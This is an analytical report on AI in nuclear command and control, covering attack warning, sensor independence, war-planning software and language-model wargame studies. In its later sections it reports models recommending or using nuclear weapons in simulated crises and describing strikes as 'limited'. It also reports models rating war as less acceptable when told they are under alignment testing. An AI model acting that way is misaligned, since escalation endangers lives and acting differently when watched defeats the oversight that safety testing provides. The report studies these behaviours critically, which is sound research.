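In January 2026, Hays sorted uses of AI into three illustrative levels of risk. The low level covers uses with limited direct strategic consequences, such as predictive maintenance, logistics, training simulators, and routine monitoring of forces and sensors. The medium level covers uses that could impair decisions, such as rerouting messages, sorting information for leaders, and helping to select targets. The high level covers uses where a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, such as automated threat assessment, retaliation triggered by a program that detects spoofing (forged signals), and launch without human approval.

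Hays's risk levels match the table at both ends but differ on readiness, a risk that Hays rates low but that can become serious once a crisis starts. The medium rating for rerouting messages also seems to depend on timing. Hays worries that software might bypass key decision-makers and unintentionally shift authority. During an attack, that shift could be as irreversible as anything on the high-risk list.

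Several of the high-risk entries in Hays's list describe a bad version of a use rather than the use itself. Threat assessment, for instance, is listed there when "opaque or unverified models" drive it. Under that wording, a readable, well-tested rule-based program could do the same job at lower risk. The list therefore supports matching the kind of AI to the function, even though it does not sort uses by kind of AI.

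The first of five principles Lin proposed in 2025 is that humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. Lin imagines an automated chain that runs from the satellites to a confident recommendation, with a human only at the end. That leader is technically "in the loop" but has only the information the machine supplied.

The second principle is that the risks of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture. A state that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, so a false warning would be less dangerous. The table's ratings therefore need adjusting for Britain, whose nuclear missiles are all on submarines.

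Lin's third principle is that international limits on AI in nuclear systems are unlikely, because inspectors cannot verify what a computer is doing as satellites can count silos. The fourth is that states can still reduce the risks of their own uses. Lin lists six conditions that make a use safer:

- the stakes are low
- a similar commercial use exists
- people have time to review the output
- a clear truth exists to test it against
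- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- some independent mechanism can limit the damage if it fails

Three of these conditions nearly match the table's cost, time and checking criteria, and a commercial counterpart often supplies examples. The last two concern how engineers install a tool, which the table leaves out. They are a useful addition because a maintenance model that mechanics can switch off is safer than one the repair schedule depends on. However, Lin's conditions omit exposure to deception, which matters a great deal when an enemy wants the software to fail.

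Lin says that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but warns that the conditions cannot be weighed against each other on a common scale. Simply counting them could mislead. A language model that drafted launch orders might meet four of the six conditions: commercial drafting tools exist, the order has a correct form, officers could write it by hand if the model failed, and a second program could block a malformed message. It would still be a poor choice because the stakes are extreme, the time is short, and a rule-based program could fill in the form with far less uncertainty.

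The fifth principle is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. Lin's main example is the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the Department of Defense continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons. Grounds for removal include financial trouble, alcohol problems and misuse of computers. Software could search the incoming records and flag cases for human review.

Using AI to identify possible insider threats is also force management, but it is much harder than predicting pump failures. Insider attacks are too rare for a model to learn from, people have reasons to hide their troubles, and nobody finds out whether a person removed from duty would have done harm. A false alert might also end someone's career. Such a tool could still help human reviewers organize records, but they should treat its flags as weak evidence.

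### Whether AI is already in NC3

The Institute for Security and Technology says AI has "long been integrated into NC3", but Shanahan found no evidence that any state even intends to integrate it. These claims seem to contradict each other partly because only the institute seems to count rule-based launch detection as AI, and partly because the institute and Shanahan are referring to different functions.

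The institute mainly means situation monitoring. Its examples are sensors that identify and track threats and software that searches large amounts of data for anomalies. Agahi seems to use a narrower definition of AI, calling the existing warning systems "semi-automated" and treating AI as something still to add. A speaker at CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* read out a much broader definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. The trajectory software of the 1960s would count as AI under that definition.

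Shanahan is concerned with newer software, especially language models, agents and groups of models that interact in unexpected ways. The claim of "no evidence" covers the NC3 systems themselves and formal decision procedures. The same article describes AI integration as "all but certain" for what Shanahan calls "nuclear-adjacent systems", such as conventional intelligence sensors. The institute largely agrees about those systems, and writes of AI in capabilities that "feed into" NC3.

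In the institute's primer, Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. If NORAD uses its output to help decide whether a nuclear attack is under way, then machine learning is already inside the formal system and Shanahan's statement is too strong. It is unclear from public accounts whether NORAD uses it this way. The primer also cites an Army laboratory's work on training classical models for constrained settings, but this is research and provides little evidence about nuclear systems.

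Most likely, rule-based software has been used in attack warning for decades, learned models have entered the intelligence and sensor networks around it, and no public evidence shows that either is used in the formal decision to use nuclear weapons. Hays claims only that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, which is narrower than Shanahan's claim and easier to defend. Lin notes that nobody outside government knows how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command, so a lack of public evidence cannot prove much.

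### What US Strategic Command plans

Shanahan's claim is weakest on intentions. In STRATCOM's March 2025 posture statement, which Hays reproduces, General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told Congress that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and for advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also saw opportunities to move towards adopting machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture", while promising to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. Cotton thus declared an aim to put AI into NC3, but he gave no schedule or list of tools.

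Cotton's speeches are more specific. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Cotton wanted help with processing intelligence, learning the status of forces and preparing options. If a president asked how to carry out an idea, Cotton wanted to answer in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Of these three functions, force status is the easiest, subject to the caution about readiness displays. Preparing options in minutes is much harder, because planners can keep the time saved only by not checking the result, which increases the risk.

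Cotton also recognized some of the dangers that Shanahan later described. *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) quotes his call for research into cascading errors, unexpected behavior and AI entering nuclear decisions indirectly.

Officers in the services that supply much of the equipment have proposed uses for AI. TWZ reports that Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs, plan upgrades and follow cybersecurity trends, all of which fit the table well. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message, because a human operator could not judge among a hundred possible signals. He also wanted a human in the loop in case the data were corrupt. But an operator who cannot judge the paths also cannot check the software's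 choice, and could at most confirm that the right message had arrived.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has been at least as ambitious. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll believes the first nation to fully and responsibly harness AI for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Almost every row of the table involves at least one of these functions. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reports that Correll, speaking at STRATCOM's annual symposium, named integrating AI and autonomous systems as one of the tasks of modernization.

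The Pentagon as a whole seems less hurried. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to conventional planning, intelligence and office work, though some nuclear work continued, including on NC3 cybersecurity.

### Could one general model do everything?

The table is based on the assumption that different jobs need different software, which recent progress makes less obvious. Mishra and Reiner describe a shift from narrow tools to general ones that can plan, reason and carry out complex work by themselves. A single general model can read a maintenance log, write a scheduling program and summarize a war plan. Buying and securing one model might also be simpler than maintaining dozens of old programs. Some analysts already want to use general models for work closer to strategy. Peters (2026), in *AI Can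 Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

The objection is right about ability, but most of the five criteria measure something else. Even with a better model, there would be no real nuclear attacks to test it on, and the president would have no more time to check its work. The model may well make fewer mistakes, but the people who approve it need to know how many fewer.

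If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To show that a warning model gives a false alarm less than once in a million assessments, testers would therefore need about three million realistic trials without an error. They would have to start again after any significant change to the model. Simulations can supply that many trials, but nobody can be sure that they resemble a real attack. Engineers can sometimes prove, however, that a small rule-based program will never make a given error on any input it accepts.

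Using one model for every function would also weaken the checks between functions. If two independent checks each miss one error in a hundred, together they miss about one in ten thousand. If the same model performs both checks, it may well miss the same error twice, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. An enemy who found a way to deceive the model could also use that method against warning, planning and maintenance at once.

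The objection is strongest when applied to building the tools. A general model could write the rule-based scheduler, invent difficult test cases for it and search its code for flaws, in peacetime and with engineers checking the work. The program that runs at the radar site would still be small, readable and repeatable. A single general model may well replace several narrow ones for tasks that mainly require breadth, such as searching intelligence reports in many languages.

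## Detecting and confirming an attack

The main protection against a false attack warning is to compare readings from two kinds of sensor that fail for different reasons. Machine learning could improve each sensor but also weaken the comparison.

### From heat to a track

A warning satellite carries an infrared sensor that repeatedly measures heat from the Earth. Software removes the steady background and looks for a bright spot that moves as a rising missile would. When it finds the spot in several successive measurements, it combines those measurements into a track, an estimate of the object's position, speed and direction with a margin of error.

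When the engines stop, the exhaust disappears and gravity determines most of the warhead's path from then on, so the software can calculate roughly where it will land. Over intercontinental range, an error of one meter per second in the estimated speed at engine cutoff moves the predicted impact point by several kilometers, enough to confuse an air base with the city next to it.

A ground radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after 20 milliseconds comes from an object 3,000 kilometers away, because the pulse travels there and back at the speed of light. This kind of radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. But it can pick out the separate objects a missile releases, including warheads, decoys and spent rocket stages, whereas a satellite that follows the exhaust can only count missiles.

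Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program* reported in April 2026 that the Space Force wanted to drop two planned missile warning satellites for the northern polar region and rely on larger numbers of cheaper ones in low and medium orbits. Eight demonstration satellites were already in low orbit, and the first operational group there would have 28. Larger constellations would provide more views of each missile and far more data for software to sort.

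The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the data. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has started, and attack assessment is an estimate of its origin, size and likely targets. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes algorithms that gather the raw feeds and characterize possible threats. The warning system automatically issues an alert when a measurement, such as an object's heat, passes a preset threshold. NORAD provides the resulting warning and assessment to the American and Canadian governments, its commander told the Senate (Guillot, 2026).

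### What a track leaves open

Software can track a rocket correctly and still give a false warning of attack, because the rocket may be part of a satellite launch or a missile test. Someone has to judge whether it is part of an attack. That judgment depends on who launched it, where it is heading, whether the launching country gave notice and what else is happening between the two governments.

Even a perfect track of a missile heading for the United States would not show what it carries. Guillot says China has begun to field a conventionally armed intercontinental missile that can reach Alaska. Officers tracking such a missile would have to infer from other information whether its warhead was nuclear.

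A false warning can therefore come from tracking something that is not a rocket or missile, or from misjudging a real one. Comparing sensors protects mainly against the first error. If a research rocket sets off both the satellites and the radars, the two will correctly agree that a rocket is there, but their agreement does not show whether it is part of an attack.

### Why the sensors have to be independent

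According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, however, the emergency conference begins on satellite data alone, minutes before radar data is available, so the two accounts are consistent only if "alert" means a confirmed warning.

Infrared sensors and radar work well together because few things cause a false alarm in both. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can resemble missile exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. The Moon's echo caused a false alarm at the new warning radar in Greenland in 1960, but the Moon looks nothing like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor.

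Some new weapons threaten this pairing. Russia says its Sarmat missile will be able to approach from the south, and Guillot thinks the aim is to evade the older warning radars. The satellites might still detect the launch, but radar confirmation could come late or not at all. Officers would then have to decide how far to trust the satellites alone.

Suppose, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, that one sensor event in a million is a real attack, and that each sensor catches 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of other events. A billion events would then include 1,000 attacks.

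| What the officers have | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 999 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 998 | About 1,000 | About 50% |
| Alarms from two sensors, when a shared model makes one repeat half of the other's false alarms | 998 | About 500,000 | About 0.2% |

A single alarm from this very accurate sensor is almost certainly false, because attacks are so rare. Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm the alarm eliminates 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. If a third independent sensor also detected an attack, the probability that the attack was real would rise to about 99.9 percent.

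In the last row, each sensor is as accurate as before when tested alone. But the same machine-learning model now cleans up the data from both, and when it mistakes something for a missile in the infrared data, it makes the same mistake in the radar data half the time. The radar alarm then only doubles the odds of an attack, whereas an independent alarm would multiply them by about 1,000. Even if the model repeated 1 percent of the false alarms, two alarms would mean a real attack only about 8 percent of the time. Testers who examined each sensor separately would miss this problem. To find it, they would have to run both sensors on the same events and count how often they fail together.

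The assumed probability of an attack before any alarm matters as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, officers might believe that one event in a thousand is an attack. A single alarm would then raise the probability of an attack to about 50 percent, and two independent alarms would raise it to about 99.9 percent. This reasoning is sound if the risk really has risen a thousandfold. But frightened people can easily overestimate the risk, which would make a false alarm more convincing when a mistaken response is also more likely.

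Sensors can also lose their independence when an alert from one changes how software interprets data from another. Defense Daily reported that General Glen VanHerck, a former NORAD commander, wanted an AI alert from one sensor to direct another, such as a satellite, to take a closer look. This does no harm if the second sensor's data still have to meet the usual threshold for detecting a missile, but it would if the software lowered that threshold because of the first alert.

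### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov later said the system had rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The software had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

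Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He did not fully trust the satellites, which had only recently entered service. The operators who checked the satellites' visual images had not seen any missiles. Radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles from American silos would still have been below its horizon.

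The software compared light with the expected pattern of a launch, and its rating reflected a good match. The rating did not depend on whether an attack with five missiles made sense. An engineer could have added a rule treating small attacks as unlikely, but it would also have cast doubt on a real attack that began with a few missiles. Petrov's reasoning could have failed in the same way, and he said afterwards that he had not been certain.

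The case therefore offers some support for including someone in the assessment who understands both the politics and the equipment's weaknesses and has the authority to reject a high confidence rating. It is poor evidence that people are generally better than machines at recognizing attacks.

### What machine learning could add

A modern model might have avoided the 1983 error if its training data had included sunlight at that angle. The most straightforward use of machine learning in warning is filtering out clutter, which is signals from harmless things such as clouds and aircraft. In a November 2026 analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing the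 infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

Both tools could help establish that a missile exists. Agahi warns that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of its political and military context, which AI may lack. News and diplomatic reports could give a language model some of that context, but testers would still have no way to measure how well it judged an enemy's intentions during a nuclear attack.

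Telling warheads from decoys is harder than removing clutter. In space there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a decoy can follow the same path as a warhead. Radars have to rely on small differences in how objects move and reflect radio waves, and a neural network might find differences that engineers have missed. Identifying decoys matters more for missile defense, which has to choose what to shoot at, than for warning. A hundred objects arriving from Russia would be an attack whichever ones were decoys, though the number of real warheads would affect how large the president judged the attack to be.

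Machine learning could also combine data that people now compare by hand. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology. The office wants software that merges radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports, partly because existing tools have difficulty separating closely spaced objects. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and send alerts with confidence scores to an analyst or directly into an automated process. Peck does not mention nuclear attack assessment as a use, so the request is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants for space and missile defense.

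Confidence scores are easy to misread. Suppose engineers train a model on simulated events, half of which are attacks, and it correctly gives an alarm a 99.9 percent chance of being an attack. If only one real event in a million is an attack, the same alarm would mean an attack about 0.1 percent of the time. To correct the score, engineers would need to know how rare attacks are, which nobody knows.

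Combining infrared and radar data early can reveal a faint missile that neither sensor would report alone, but it also replaces two separate assessments with one. A safer design would use separate software to assess each sensor's data, with the combined model as an additional check. An alarm from the combined model should not count as confirmation of either sensor, because the model uses the same measurements.

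Missile defense also needs a lower alarm threshold than a decision about retaliation, though both can use the same tracks. The Department of the Air Force (2026) plans to expand the Space Force's missile warning in collaboration with Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. An interceptor crew would want a very sensitive detector, because a false alarm might waste an interceptor but a missed missile could destroy a city. For a president considering retaliation, a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while a missed warning would still leave the submarines able to respond.

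### What happened to Pathfinder

Pathfinder, which Mishra and Reiner cite as an example of AI that merges data from over 300 sensors, was mainly an air-defense program. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU Annual Report* for 2020 calls it Air Threat Response. It combined feeds from radars, aircraft beacons, flight plans and weather services to find threats in North American airspace. The unit handed it over to NORAD and US Northern Command in September 2020. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data* describes its use against cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that its supplier also planned to add space surveillance data. But none of these accounts describes it as confirming a ballistic missile attack.

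VanHerck said in 2021 that NORAD's air-defense sectors were already using Pathfinder. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) reports a test on data from 2015, in which Pathfinder easily found a small gyrocopter that had reached central Washington without any single system recognizing it. The test showed that the data contained enough information to detect the gyrocopter, but the testers knew what they were looking for, and one success doesn't show how often the program raises false alarms. GovCIO Media & Research reported that NORAD had previously used only about 2 percent of its radar data from Canada and Alaska. Using all of it gives the software about 50 times as much data, which creates more opportunities both to detect real threats and to raise false alarms.

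The head of the Defense Innovation Unit told C4ISRNET that Pathfinder had saved operators minutes on a decision they had about 12 minutes to make. That may be true, but a few months earlier the program's director could not give Air & Space Forces Magazine any figures showing that it sped up the work.

Pathfinder's current status is unclear. In August 2024, Northern Command, which shares a commander with NORAD, was moving to the Maven Smart System, an AI-based data-sharing platform, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. By September, the Air Force had also installed its Cloud-Based Command and Control program in all of NORAD's air-defense sectors. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) says it combines hundreds of radar and data feeds, much as Pathfinder did. Guillot's March 2026 statement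 to the Senate does not mention Pathfinder, whose five-year contract should have ended around then unless the Air Force extended it. The newer systems most likely took over Pathfinder's work, though neither article says so.

Pathfinder is therefore weak evidence that machine learning helps assess ballistic missile attacks. There is better evidence for older, rule-based software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, says that the United States uses rule-based AI to merge data from several command centers for tactical warning. The report lists this use as low-stakes, a label that is reasonable for moving and formatting data but not for judging whether an attack is real.

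### Scarce examples and deliberate deception

A warning model has no real attacks to learn from, so it depends on test launches and simulations. North Korea alone conducted more than a dozen intercontinental missile tests between 2022 and 2024, according to Guillot. However, its newest missile, the Hwasong-20, had not flown by March 2026, so there was no signature for a model to learn. Tests also usually involve one missile at a time, whereas a real attack might involve hundreds while the enemy jams or destroys sensors.

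Simulations can supply the missing training data, but a model may learn the simulation designers' assumptions and then fail when a real attack looks different. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) illustrates this brittleness with a program that consistently won Atari games but failed when students added one or two random pixels to the screen. Rautenbach also worries that trainers who expect hostility could teach a warning model to treat an opponent's routine activity as preparation for an attack.

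Deception makes the shortage worse. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that an opponent can corrupt the data a neural network learns from, as well as fool the network once it is trained. It adds that special training could make a network harder to fool but that nobody had a complete solution. In missile warning, the opponent also supplies much of the legitimate training data, because the examples come from its test launches, and it could make its missiles behave differently in a war.

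An attacker would usually want to hide a launch, while someone hoping to provoke a war between two other countries might want to fake one. Testers therefore need to try both kinds of deception, but they can try only the tricks they think of. Separate sensors with separate software also help, because a deceiver would have to fool each system.

### More time or more pressure

Supporters of automating attack warning expect it to give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues think it could, if used properly, by processing information quickly. Suppose software cut the warning teams' first assessment from three minutes to one. On Blair's timetable, the president might then hear the options at minute seven instead of minute nine. But the radars would still confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, because they cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The deadline for launching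 the silo missiles would also stay the same. The president would therefore gain two minutes, all of them before the attack was confirmed.

Those two minutes could help reach a missing adviser. They could also make things worse if the conference moved straight to a recommendation and pressed for an answer before the radars reported. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop similarly worried that AI could shorten the time for a decision, because rapid analysis encourages people to decide quickly. Little direct evidence supports either prediction, since both concern how people would behave in a situation that has never occurred.

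VanHerck hoped AI would bring a much larger gain by finding signs of a threat days ahead. That would leave time to check the evidence and talk to the other government. But signs of preparation are much weaker evidence of an attack than a launch is, and a country that put its forces on alert because of them could alarm its opponent into doing the same.

Better accuracy would be more valuable than a faster alert. If a model helped officers dismiss a false track by minute four, they would have no reason to bring the president into an emergency conference. Rautenbach recommends changing policy to gain more time in a real attack, such as by giving up launch on warning or taking silo missiles off high alert. A president who did not have to launch the silo missiles before they were hit could wait for radar data, and even for evidence that a warhead had landed. The Federation of American Scientists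 workshop also noted that there are ways to gain decision time without AI, and that the United States has no known guidance for comparing them.

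## War plans and advice to the president

Once the warning teams have reported an attack, the president needs to know what is about to be hit, how the United States could respond and what the attacker wants. "Decision support" can mean software that helps answer any of these three very different questions. Programs can reliably compute when weapons will arrive and which forces will survive. They can also generate response options, provided people set the limits first. But nobody has a way to test whether a program is good at judging an adversary's intentions.

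### Computing the facts

According to Saltini and colleagues, when sensors report a launch, decision-support software immediately calculates each missile's path, likely impact point and time to target. Other programs track which American forces are ready, so nobody has to poll the bases by hand. Saltini and colleagues inferred parts of this account from public documents because the details are classified.

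Rule-based software suits these calculations because the answers follow from physics and arithmetic. If two teams write separate programs and get different arrival times from the same data, at least one program has a bug. Optimization software suits questions such as which missiles could reach a list of targets soonest.

Estimates of surviving forces need more care because they depend on assumptions about the enemy. Suppose Russia aims two warheads at each of the 400 silo missiles, and each warhead has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its silo. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of surviving, so about 16 would be left. If each warhead's chance is 70 percent, about 36 would be left. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but changing one assumption about Russian accuracy more than doubles the estimate. The display should therefore show a range and the assumption behind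 it.

A language model could turn these results into readable sentences, but it might change a number while doing so. Briefers would do better to read the figures directly from the program that calculated them.

### Generating options within limits

Adaptive planning means revising war plans, including their target lists, as a crisis develops. Older planning software worked from fixed flight profiles and logistics. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to continuously generate and compare strike options, rank targets by threat, importance and current position, and suggest a different weapon when a target moves. Officers would see the data behind each ranking and could override it.

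Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the National Security Council, makes the best case for such software in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. During a nuclear war, officers would have to track which targets other weapons had already destroyed and whether one American warhead might destroy another on its way in. Software could remove targets that no longer need a strike. It might also reduce the number of weapons used. If planners have only an old location for a mobile missile launcher, they might assign two or three nuclear weapons to it. With better information, they might need only a conventional weapon already nearby.

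But ranking options requires value judgments as well as data. Suppose option A would destroy 90 percent of an enemy's launchers and kill 2 million civilians, while option B would destroy 80 percent and kill 200,000. A program that combines these figures into one score will rank A higher only if it gives each extra percentage point of launchers destroyed more weight than 180,000 lives. Satellite images cannot supply that weighting. If engineers build it into a scoring formula, or a model learns it from old war plans, part of the president's decision is made without anyone noticing.

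Political leaders should therefore set limits in peacetime, such as cities that no option may strike or a maximum number of expected deaths. The program would discard any option that broke a limit before ranking the rest, and testers could check beforehand that it always did. For the remaining options, the program could show launchers destroyed and civilian deaths as separate figures. These limits would still depend on good data. A program that underestimates deaths will let through options that it should discard, and one that wrongly marks a launcher as destroyed will leave that launcher off the list of targets.

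Limits would matter even more after a first nuclear strike. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control expert who spoke alongside Vaddi, insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects leaders to delegate later ones, perhaps even to AI. Vaddi imagines a president approving a whole option and autonomous weapons then striking its targets without separate approval for each. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now. If one did, the limits in its software would have to replace those separate approvals.

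### Why intentions have no answer key

A president under attack would also want to know what the enemy was trying to achieve. An enemy trying to destroy the United States calls for a different response from one trying to avoid defeat in a regional war, yet the first few missiles might look the same in both cases.

Companies have tried to predict attacks with machine learning. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, mention work by the consultancy Rhombus Power and by contractors who worked with US special forces, including a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. Insurgents attack often, so analysts can compare a forecast with what happened a few days later. Nobody has a similar record for nuclear attacks, and even after a nuclear crisis, analysts wouldn't learn what the enemy would have done if the president had chosen differently.

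Testers could ask a model about past crises, but most models were trained on accounts of how those crises ended. They could also compare its answers with those of experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) decided against this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* because experts can disagree starkly, so a fair comparison would need answers from a wide range of people. They measured how a model's answers vary and what changes them, but not whether the answers are right.

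### Language models in simulated crises

Early experiments used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run fictional countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

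The best-known recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each leader predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe.

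At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by making GPT-5.2's choices more severe.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
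| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, because each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself. Some of the tactical nuclear use may have been accidental, since the figures for all-out war include accidents.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. This is worrying because a president facing an incoming attack also has a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could have caused part of the difference.

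The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models never chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but a concession would usually have lost them territory. The experiment shows that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that rewards their use, but it provides much less evidence about what they would advise a president who wanted to avoid a war.

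Press coverage overstated the result. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a headline saying that models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war and calls it accurate, but no humans played in Payne's tournament. The commentary also says that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, but that figure is the share of games in which either side did so at least once.

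Jensen and colleagues found a much lower rate per decision. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that offers a language model for military planners, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They gave 9,514 versions of these scenarios to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Every model chose to use them in less than 2 percent.

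Part of the gap between 2 and 95 percent arises because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games had about 31 each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The scoring rules and the growing hostility within each game probably explain much of the rest.

### How the set-up changes the answer

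Three of the 2026 experiments tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, with very different results. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, it chose nuclear use in 1.9 percent of escalation answers, the highest rate of any model. In the game in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched a nuclear strike in every English-language run when the two sides were level, and in 53 percent when its side was winning. In the third experiment, its average willingness to start a war fell from 27 out of 100 to almost zero after researchers added one sentence.

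In Touchent's game, launching was the winning move. The model advised a country whose leaders expected to win against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. Unsurprisingly, five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs under every condition. More surprisingly, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Instructing it to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate from 40 to 93 percent. An operator could easily add such an instruction, hoping to get more careful advice.

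In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a full-scale war in scenarios that did not mention nuclear weapons. Adding a single sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, and every model's score fell. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian casualties were the most important for 12 when it was included. A model could therefore seem more cautious in a recognizable safety test than it would be in use.

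Not every experiment found aggressive models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with humans in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to the humans' at first but diverged in later rounds, and the models explained their choices by stressing stability and cooperation. But calm language is weak evidence of restraint. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a plan for several tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

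Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. By September, Chupilkin was using GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and those are no longer the newest either. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how current models behave. The sensitivity to wording persists in the newer models Chupilkin used, though nobody has repeated the nuclear experiments on them.

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs of the same prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model's answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. A president's staff who asked only once would not know whether another run would have produced a different answer. Greater consistency would not solve the problem, because the most consistent model in these scenarios, Gemini,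 also chose nuclear use most often.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Unreliable advice does less harm if people check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject output that deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those who knew least tended slightly towards algorithm aversion, and those who knew most were better balanced.

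*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task and were less prone to automation bias. Military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, although the study cannot prove it. The result is mildly encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, not senior officers in a nuclear crisis, and nobody has run such an experiment on a president.

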